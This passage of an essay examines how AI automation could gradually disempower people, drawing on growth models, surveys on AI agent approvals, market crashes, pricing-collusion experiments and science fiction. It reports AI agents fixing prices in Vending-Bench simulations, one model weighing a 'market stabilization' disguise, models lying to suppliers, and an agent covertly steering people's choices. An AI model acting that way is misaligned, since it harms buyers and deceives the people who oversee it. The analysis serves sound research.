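How much this matters depends partly on how large the advantage of removing people is. In an illustrative economy, automated firms start with 1 per cent of all business capital and supervised firms have the other 99 per cent. Both reinvest everything they earn. If *s₀* is the automated firms' share at the start, *sₜ* is their share after *t* years, and *a* and *b* are the yearly returns of automated and supervised firms, then:

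sₜ / (1 − sₜ) = [s₀ / (1 − s₀)] × [(1 + a) / (1 + b)]ᵗ

The left side is the odds, the amount of automated capital per unit of supervised capital. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 1 to 1 when automated firms own half the capital, so they have to grow 99-fold. Each year multiplies them by the ratio of the two growth factors. If automated capital returns 8 per cent and supervised capital returns 5 per cent, that ratio is 1.08/1.05, or about 1.029. The time needed is then ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 163 years.

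| Automated firms' return | Supervised firms' return | Years until automated firms hold half | Average yearly loss of capital that would cancel their advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.5% | about 990 | 0.5% |
| 8% | 5% | about 163 | 2.8% |
| 30% | 8% | about 25 | 16.9% |

The first two rows fit Christiano's view, because they leave several generations to notice a problem. The last row fits Critch's view, because if a government took 25 years to agree on a response, automated firms would by then hold half of the economy's capital.

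The formula depends on returns staying constant, but several things could change them, including demand. The automized firms' capital would grow about 280,000-fold over 163 years at 8 per cent, or about 700-fold over 25 years at 30 per cent, and the firms would have to find profitable uses for all of it. Their returns would probably fall long before they owned half, unless they bought enormous amounts from one another, as in the production web.

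Governments could also freeze the shares where they were by taxing only the automated firms' returns. A 37.5 per cent tax would reduce a return of 8 per cent to 5. If the returns were 30 and 8 per cent, the tax would have to be about 73 per cent. Shareholders could have the same effect by taking dividends, since a firm that earns 8 per cent and pays out three percentage points grows no faster than one that earns and reinvests 5 per cent.

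Supervision can be profitable if it prevents errors. In the 163-year case, one mistake per decade that destroyed a quarter of the automated firms' capital would cancel their advantage. Such errors are a realistic obstacle for now, because most AI-run businesses have lost money even with people correcting them. In the 25-year case, however, the loss would have to be about 84 per cent every decade.

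Supervised firms can also copy their rivals, which could slow the takeover or speed it up. If they adopt the same software but keep their people, and so earn 7.5 per cent instead of 5, automated firms would need 990 years rather than 163 to hold half of all capital. If they drop supervision, their own capital becomes automated. If 5 per cent of the remaining supervised capital switched this way every year, automated firms would hold half after about 13 years, even if they earned no more than anyone else. A takeover by conversion could therefore be much faster than one by growth. The kitchenware firm is an example of conversion, since its owner gradually turned it into an automated firm rather than losing it to an automated rival.

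### Why firms might not switch back

Hendrycks and colleagues expect firms' conversion to AI to become harder to reverse at each stage. In their scenario, AI systems start by writing emails and handling administration, then run complex projects, supervise departments and manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Governments face the same problem with their armed forces, because a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals.

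Critch's control loop does not include this dependence. Competition explains why a firm removes people, but if it were the only force, the firm might bring them back when competition eased. Dependence would prevent that, because the firm would have to hire and train people for work that nobody on its staff had done for years. However, Hendrycks and colleagues present the process as close to inevitable and leave little room for oversight that saves a firm more than it costs. When an employee stopped Anthropic's shop agents from signing an illegal onion contract, the intervention cost the business far less than a prosecution would have.

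### Are firms removing human approval?

Surveys from late 2026 suggest that many organisations are letting AI act without a person's approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers let AI take actions that would have needed approval from a person a year earlier. Of those surveyed, 84 per cent said they could see how AI systems used their data, but only 49 per cent could audit every action an agent took. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do because nobody wants to disrupt useful work.

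Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a larger survey, of 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Between 54 and 59 per cent, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without approval. The survey also offers some evidence of motive, since 87 per cent said AI projects needed faster authorisation if their companies were to stay competitive. Nine in ten of that group also wanted more effective controls. This resembles Critch's boardroom, where directors speed up a process they don't fully trust. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, a quarter reported losing track of what it was doing or what it had permission to do.

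However, Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of companies hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, although 90 per cent want to move towards autonomous IT within two years. The results are compatible because a company can let an agent reset passwords by itself and still insist that a person approve changes to its main network. The surveys count companies that have removed some approvals, so they can't show how many important decisions people still make.

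Records of what users do are more reliable than managers' impressions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had apparently switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

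Anthropic also looked at individual actions that agents took for its business customers. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. The data cover one company's models up to early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. The data also don't measure the effect of competition, since programmers who are tired of approving each action will turn off the approval step whether or not their rivals have.

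Fewer human approvals can be an improvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It recommends reserving human decisions for risky or irreversible steps and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A survey that only counted approvals would show little difference between a firm that followed this advice and a careless one.

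AI companies have gone furthest in handing work over to AI, and they compete unusually hard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this speeds up its work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI companies hand over carrying out research, reviewing it and deciding what to do. Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. It led under 1 per cent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

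People become the slowest part of an automated process. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session, making the agent ten times faster would cut its two hours of work by only 1.8 hours, while removing the waits would save eight. As models get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the session, though for some of that time the user is probably away rather than checking the work.

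Human review of AI agents' work has already become very selective. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people read about 50 of them, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. This small fraction would matter less if the monitors reliably picked out the 50 that most needed human review. OpenAI also passes only a small fraction of its coding agents' work to human reviewers.

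The third kind of work has changed least. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. The 26 per cent figure covers work in which people supervise the agent and approve its output, so it doesn't mean Claude makes a quarter of the company's important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues still expect the companies to hand over these decisions too, citing the companies' own forecasts that AI will develop its successors without people by 2027 or 2028.

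An approval also protects people only if the person giving it might refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. A firm can check its staff by recording how long they take to approve proposals and how many they reject, or by inserting a few bad proposals to see who notices. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers.

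## What happens in markets that move faster than people can intervene?

Trading on a modern stock exchange is too fast for anyone to review each order. People can only set limits beforehand and halt trading when something goes wrong. Two well-documented failures show how effective these controls are. Software has also set prices at online shops and petrol stations for years, which provides evidence on whether an automated market still serves its buyers.

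### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. It soon recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

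A fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the same manager more than five hours.

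The rule makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts briefly and avoid large positions. They soon sold what they had bought, often to one another, and each resale added to the volume. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the selling program sells 9,000 in the next. If the traders pass those 9,000 around five times, they add 45,000 to the volume, and the selling program sells another 4,050 a minute later, even though no new buyer has appeared. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 pm, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-minis but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

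At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This interrupted the resales long enough for other buyers to come in, and the price began to climb. The selling program kept running after the pause, since the firm sold continuously from 2:32 until 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

Shares took longer to recover because they trade on many exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers. CME Group records that Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-minis started to rise. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

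The regulators took almost five months to report on the crash, which was far longer than the crash itself lasted. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. There is still dispute over how much the selling program, the high-frequency traders and Sarao each contributed.

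### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop its own software and failed. IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* (2013) traces the fault to 2005, when the firm moved a section of code, which broke an old function in its router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges. The firm no longer needed the function but left it in place. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function. The router no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

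Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which triggered the old function on those servers too. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

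Knight's staff had the authority to shut the router down, but they did not understand the fault quickly enough to use it well. A limit set in advance doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the SEC's market access rule, which Knight had broken, requires brokers to have controls against duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, a program that cut off the router at $20 million in losses would have acted in about two minutes.

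### What a circuit breaker requires

The five-second pause in E-minis was triggered by a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. After 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares that apply on every exchange. A wider rule halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent the market closes for the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. The version in force during the flash crash did not halt trading, because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow and the Dow fell only about 9 per cent.

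A circuit breaker needs an operator that all traders must go through and a public price to measure. It also needs buyers who have money and just need time to act. Without such buyers, a halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China began halting share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who feared they would be unable to sell later rushed to sell first. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

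Some failures hardly show up in prices. Knight's router spread its orders over 154 stocks, and the greatest danger that morning was the firm's own growing position, which no exchange was measuring.

### How software learns to keep prices high

Buyers can also lose money slowly, without any sudden price movement for a circuit breaker to detect. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because the threat of retaliation deters price cuts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each pay 1.00 to supply a unit. If all of them charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, while its rivals' profits drop to 0.08. But if the rivals then start competing, everyone earns about 0.08, and after two such rounds the price-cutter has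 lost more than it gained.

Software can find this out by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much each price will eventually earn in each situation. After every round it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the situation (for example, last round's prices), *a* is the price the program chose, and π is the profit it made. The last term is the best it can expect from the new situation *s′*, discounted by δ because the money comes later. The learning rate α sets how far one round changes the estimate. If a price cut brings a good profit once but leads to a situation in which the rival also charges a low price, the entry for cutting falls. Once that entry has fallen in both sellers' tables, neither cuts its price, though nobody told either program to cooperate.

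Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed this with two Q-learning programs in a two-seller version of the same market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. They measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtained:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The three profits are the actual average (π̄), the competitive level (πᴺ) and the monopoly level (πᴹ). The programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both gradually returned to the high price. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for a real shop.

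Petrol stations provide the best-known field evidence. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, and Assad and colleagues compared margins before and after adoption. In places with two competing stations, margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. The rise was 28 per cent in a 2020 version of the study. The researchers had to infer which stations had the software from abrupt changes in how they set prices, so they could not examine how the programs worked.

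Q-learning is also an unusually favourable case for collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Of the 28 pairings, which included each program against a copy of itself, 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Other critics argue that some apparent collusion arises only because the programs stopped experimenting too early. That would matter for the theory, but customers would pay the high price either way.

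### Language models as price-setters

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and ran them for 300 rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, without needing hundreds of thousands of rounds. They could not communicate, but the plans they wrote for themselves mentioned the danger of price wars.

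Lee repeated the experiment with four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. Markets of Claude agents obtained 79 per cent of the possible extra profit, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT agents obtained none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and they lost customers. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although a market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive. Gemini tended to raise the price and then earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. A regulator that fined whoever raised the price first might therefore miss the firms that gained most.

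The set-up around the model also affects prices. In Bichler and colleagues' market, agents that saw every recent price, including their rivals', and posted a new price each round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds moved towards competition. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

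Having more sellers may make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents running a DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to settle into collusion, four took 542, and five had not colluded after 1,000. But Lee's Claude and Gemini markets also had four sellers and kept prices high within 200 rounds, so the number of sellers needed to protect buyers depends on the model. In all these experiments, costs never change and no new seller can enter to undercut the others, which makes collusion easier than it would be in most real markets.

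Trading programs can learn similar restraint. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders with private information about a share's value, each using a program that learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs traded less aggressively than they would have under competition and made larger profits. Some kept this up by punishing aggressive trades, while others had wrongly given up aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses, which raised their profits because they all made the same mistake.

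Competition law generally requires an agreement, and none of these programs made one.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

AI agents made agreements on prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' test in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The price of water rose to $3, according to Futurism.

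Later Claude models varied widely in how often they colluded. In 12 runs of another business simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 formed cartels in four and Claude Fable 5 in nine, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

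GPT-6 Sol did not collude either, and it won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. So a model can do well in this market without colluding. All three models did lie to suppliers, however. These results come from few games. Fable 5 also sometimes reasoned that its customers were not real, so it might behave differently in a real shop.

The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can change this behaviour. Businesses that use the models may find it harder to change. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which forbidding collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. A cartel arranged by email leaves evidence for investigators, but agents that learned to follow one another's prices without emailing would be much harder to prosecute.

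### When agents also do the buying

Buyers could defend themselves with their own agents, which can compare far more offers than a person would. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met every requirement at the lowest price, and the businesses' agents answered its questions. A suitable order was worth twice its average price to the customer. A meal with an average price of $20 was therefore worth $40, so a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22, or lost the $18 if the restaurant lacked something they had asked for.

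The strongest models came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search. Showing an agent 100 results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the extra businesses.

Every model also chose the first offer it received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over answering third. In such a market a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food, much as trading firms pay for faster connections to an exchange.

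Some businesses in the simulation used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but the hidden text could divert every payment made by GPT-4o and some small open models. The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. In December 2025, the employees described what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents bargained for them without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals were honored, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel trials, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented others. For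 the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than Haiku did. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38.

People represented by Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs, and 11 of the 28 who had experienced both models preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. A buyer could normally replace a bad agent, but these people had no reason to.

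Sellers can also adjust to customers' AI assistants. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which contracts included an optional extra that customers had to cancel by a deadline. Customers without an assistant cancelled in time on 36 per cent of rentals, while customers whose assistant could act for them did so on 97 per cent. The assistants would have saved their users $13.70 a day if sellers had changed nothing, but sellers cut the fees and raised the daily rate, which reduced the saving to $8.70. Customers without assistants did not pay detectably more. A seller that accepted cancellations only by phone could reduce assisted customers' success rate to 13 per cent.

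AI sellers can charge less than people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated trades in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. Prices were mostly between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people, and customers usually gained more. However, a much larger share of trade went to a single seller. Fraud depended heavily on the sellers' instructions and was often almost universal among agents told to serve their own interests.

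### Warnings about AI in finance

Financial authorities worry about both speed and collusion. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make such stress more likely, or collude without its managers' knowledge.

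The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked data. It paid particular attention to firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. In January 2026 a committee of the British parliament urged the Bank of England and the country's financial regulator to run stress tests designed for AI. Using more suppliers might make firms less likely to sell all at once, but Lee's results from mixed markets suggest it would do little against collusion.

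These warnings are about what might happen, and there is little public evidence that language models trade by themselves on a large scale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names Jump Trading and the investment firm Balyasny as users of Claude Fable 5.2, but the firms may use it for research or programming.

### An economy has no exchange operator

Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which gave the people who stopped the fall in E-minis an advantage that a government facing Critch's production web would lack. Stopping a fall in shares was already harder in 2010. The table compares both markets with a network of automated firms that trade directly with one another.

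| | E-minis in 2010 | Shares in 2010 | Network of automated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt all trade? | The exchange | No single exchange | Nobody |
| What reveals a problem? | One public price | Many public prices | Perhaps nothing, if goods stay cheap |
| What does a short halt cost? | Very little | Little | Late deliveries, possibly of food or medicine |
| Can anyone reverse the trades? | Yes, soon afterwards | Yes, for extreme prices | Rarely, once firms have used the materials |

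Banks, ports and electricity suppliers can each stop part of an economy, but a firm may be able to pay another way or use another port, just as orders for Accenture shares could go to other exchanges.

Physical production gives people more time to intervene. Software can send four million orders before anyone finds the fault, but a mine or factory takes months or years to build, and inspectors can visit the site. Knight's failure is therefore a poor model for the growth of a production web, but a better one for a single automated firm that commits all its money to bad contracts in a morning. A spending limit would protect that firm, as it would have protected Knight.

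Extra time is less useful against harm that people don't recognise. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and the first evidence that it had raised margins appeared in 2020. Drivers could see the price every day, but they couldn't see what it would have been without the software.

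## Could an economy grow while serving people less?

An economy could keep growing while people mattered less to it, because sellers need customers with money, and those customers don't have to be people. The final buyers have nearly always been people, so even drivers who overpay for petrol get the petrol. If companies or AI systems come to hold most of the purchasing power, or to spend people's money for them, production will follow the choices of those companies or systems.

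### "The Midas Plague": compulsory consumption

In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots and cheap energy produce far more than anyone wants, and the government makes people use it up. EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl* explains that the Ration Board's stamps oblige people to consume instead of permitting them to buy. Anyone who falls behind gets more stamps. The poorest people have the largest quotas and struggle to use their mansions and luxury cars and finish their enormous meals, while the rich may live in one-room houses. Morey Fry, the main character, works one day a week because consuming takes up the rest of his time, according to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954*.

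The quotas guarantee a user for every product, so producers never have to cut back. People still choose among products, but the Ration Board decides how much they consume. Ryder (2020), in *Lessons from science fiction*, argues that consumption becomes mechanical in the story, and that the only freedom left is not to consume, which belongs to the very rich.

Morey escapes by having his robots consume the goods, and becomes a hero for it. Ansible's *Frederik Pohl* mentions the "satisfaction circuits" that the Ration Board requires in the robots, so they also have something like a taste for the goods they wear out. The factories can now expand indefinitely without any person using what they make, and an economist who counted the robots' consumption would see no change.

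Yet people in Pohl's world are better off, because they no longer have to eat meals they don't want. An economy that serves people less is therefore not always worse for them. It becomes worse when the machines use up something people need, as in "Autofac", where the factories are exhausting the minerals. This is hardly a problem in Pohl's world, where goods are plentiful.

The premise came from Horace Gold, the editor of the magazine *Galaxy*, who had offered it to almost all his regular writers. OverDrive reports that everyone, including Pohl, told him it lacked credibility. The obvious objection is that a government could just close some factories, but producers with political influence would rather have guaranteed sales. Real governments have given in to milder versions of this demand. In the 1980s, European governments bought and stored huge quantities of butter that farmers could not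 sell.

### Economics 2.0: a market that people cannot join

People in Pohl's story consume too much because the system depends on them as customers, whereas the economy in the later chapters of Stross's *Accelerando* doesn't need them at all. By the 2070s, capitalism has collapsed because a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 allocates resources better than markets do. Money in this system measures originality, meaning whatever lets one mind outmanoeuvre another, and ordinary people have very little originality to sell.

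Some people try to keep up by copying their minds into computers. They can run faster and make more copies, but the copies compete for the same work and push down its price. Others extend their minds until they can take full part, but by then they have become logs of bids and requests and are no longer conscious. People who stay as they are can't even learn to invest in the new system, which Manfred Macx's grandson Sirhan says is as hard as retraining as a seagull.

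Refugees from this economy live in floating cities on Saturn, where food, housing and clothes are free. A guide for new arrivals says their new society is richer than any they have heard of, but "a poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. The society bans forming limited liability companies. Contracts with anyone who uses Economics 2.0 are legal but foolish, and the guide advises against them. This advice is sensible because a person couldn't tell a fair contract from a ruinous one. The Anthropic employees who didn't notice that their weaker AI agents got them worse prices had the same problem on a small scale.

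The refugees' comfort does not last either. The new economy turns planets into computers, which block so much sunlight that plants on Earth begin to die. Macx's daughter Amber campaigns to evacuate the solar system before the machines' owners take the rest. The owners could do this without hating people, because the matter and sunlight are worth more to them for computing. In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, Marszalski (2021) calls the novel's view of the economic future dystopian and notes that every human economy so far has existed to meet the needs of biological people.

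Stross makes the exclusion more complete than it might be in practice. People already own shares in companies whose business they don't understand, and a loyal agent could trade in Economics 2.0 on their behalf. The AI that governs the refugees' city is close to such an agent, and is far more intelligent than they are. It helps them because it chooses to associate with minds like theirs, and they could do little if it chose otherwise.

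### Why the economy has served people so far

Stross describes the result of such a change in detail but says little about how it comes about. Kulveit and colleagues set out an argument for how today's economy could move in the same direction.

A person buying coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas she has never met, who supply it mostly for their own benefit. She can pay because other people find her work useful too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. People are therefore both the main customers and the main suppliers, so production follows human wants even though no one directs it to.

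Employers still needed people after earlier machines arrived. A calculator took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. AI may take over both, along with most other mental work. Employers would then stop needing people, and people who lost their wages would have less to spend. AI would also choose more of what firms and households buy, so even the spending that remained would reflect people's wishes less directly.

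Besides competition, Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons firms would go along with this. A trained AI system can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for staff, but face few similar costs for AI. People may also stop learning a trade they expect machines to take over, and firms may stop teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled workers then makes the machines necessary, perhaps before they do the work very well.

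The argument is stronger about wages than about purchasing power. If about 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, much of the rest already goes to owners of property and businesses. Pensioners also buy coffee without working. Their example shows that people can have a claim on what an economy produces other than through work, but it doesn't prove that a whole population could live this way, because pensioners depend partly on savings and partly on laws that working people support.

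### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The loss of influence could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet their own needs.

An illustrative economy shows how the milder form could pass for success. It produces 100 units in the starting year, and people consume 65 of them. Output then grows by 20 per cent a year and human consumption by 3 per cent. People's share after *t* years is:

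hₜ = 65% × (1.03 / 1.20)ᵗ

| Year | Total output | Human consumption | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 5 | 249 | 75 | 30% |
| 10 | 619 | 87 | 14% |
| 15 | 1,541 | 101 | 7% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 117 | 3% |

After 20 years, people consume about 81 per cent more than they did at the start, an increase most governments would welcome, but the output of everything else has grown about 106-fold. A manufacturer looking for a large market would have little reason to make goods for people. This result depends heavily on output growing by 20 per cent a year, a rate no large country has sustained for decades. If output grew by 5 per cent a year instead, people's consumption would still make up 44 per cent of it after 20 years.

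Kulveit and colleagues consider even this milder outcome an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards the goals they choose. Most activity might go into building computers and running calculations that no person understands or wants.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute if prices rise for things that both people and machines need, such as land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household spent 40 per cent of its income on food, energy and rent, and its income then rose by 81 per cent over 20 years. If the prices of these necessities rose fivefold over the same period, or about 8.4 per cent a year, the same amounts would cost twice the household's original income. The household could no longer afford them, even if films and games were almost free.

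Suppliers may also stop serving people. If machines buy nearly everything, a company might stop making farm equipment and make parts for data centres instead, and some necessities could become unavailable at any price people could afford. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

### Do the machines still work for their owners?

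The figures in the table fit two different economies. People might own all the machines and reinvest almost everything they earn, and they could then consume far more whenever they liked. Or institutions that answer to nobody might control the other 97 per cent of output, and people would have no say over how much they received.

The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people own the capital. When a machine replaces a worker, the income that went to wages goes to the machine's owner instead. People could live on income from what they own, as landlords do, even if the economy no longer needed their work.

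In his essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humanity to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit, but within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

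One reason was that the landowners' wealth was in land, while most of the growth was in factories. They could have diversified, as people do now through index funds, but those funds mostly hold large established companies, and much of the growth in a new industry goes to start-ups that outsiders find hard to invest in. Landowners also couldn't charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because he knew better than they did how much a factory would earn there. He kept the difference and reinvested it.

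The effect depends on how much of the new wealth newcomers keep. Suppose they take half of it each time the economy doubles, and existing owners share the other half in proportion to what they hold. Newcomers from one round count as existing owners in the next. The original owners' share of total wealth falls to 75 per cent after one doubling and to about 6 per cent after ten, which would take 38 years at 20 per cent growth. They would still be about 58 times richer than at the start. If newcomers kept only 1 per cent of the new wealth, the original owners would still hold 95 per cent of the total after ten doublings, and it would take about 138 doublings for their share to fall to half. Millidge is right that the original owners are eventually diluted if newcomers keep any of the new wealth, but his argument works only if they keep a large part of it. He thinks existing owners probably capture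 less than half of new value today, though this is a rough guess.

The historical comparison also has a gap, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people, so humanity's share of capital did not fall. It would fall this time only if AI systems could accumulate wealth for themselves. The law does not let software own property in its own name, although a zero-member LLC might get around that. Several readers disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only surviving families and leaves out those that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform.

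Millidge expects AI to worsen the principal-agent problem, because AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones and would work in industries that the owners barely understood. AI managers could therefore gain control long before they owned anything.

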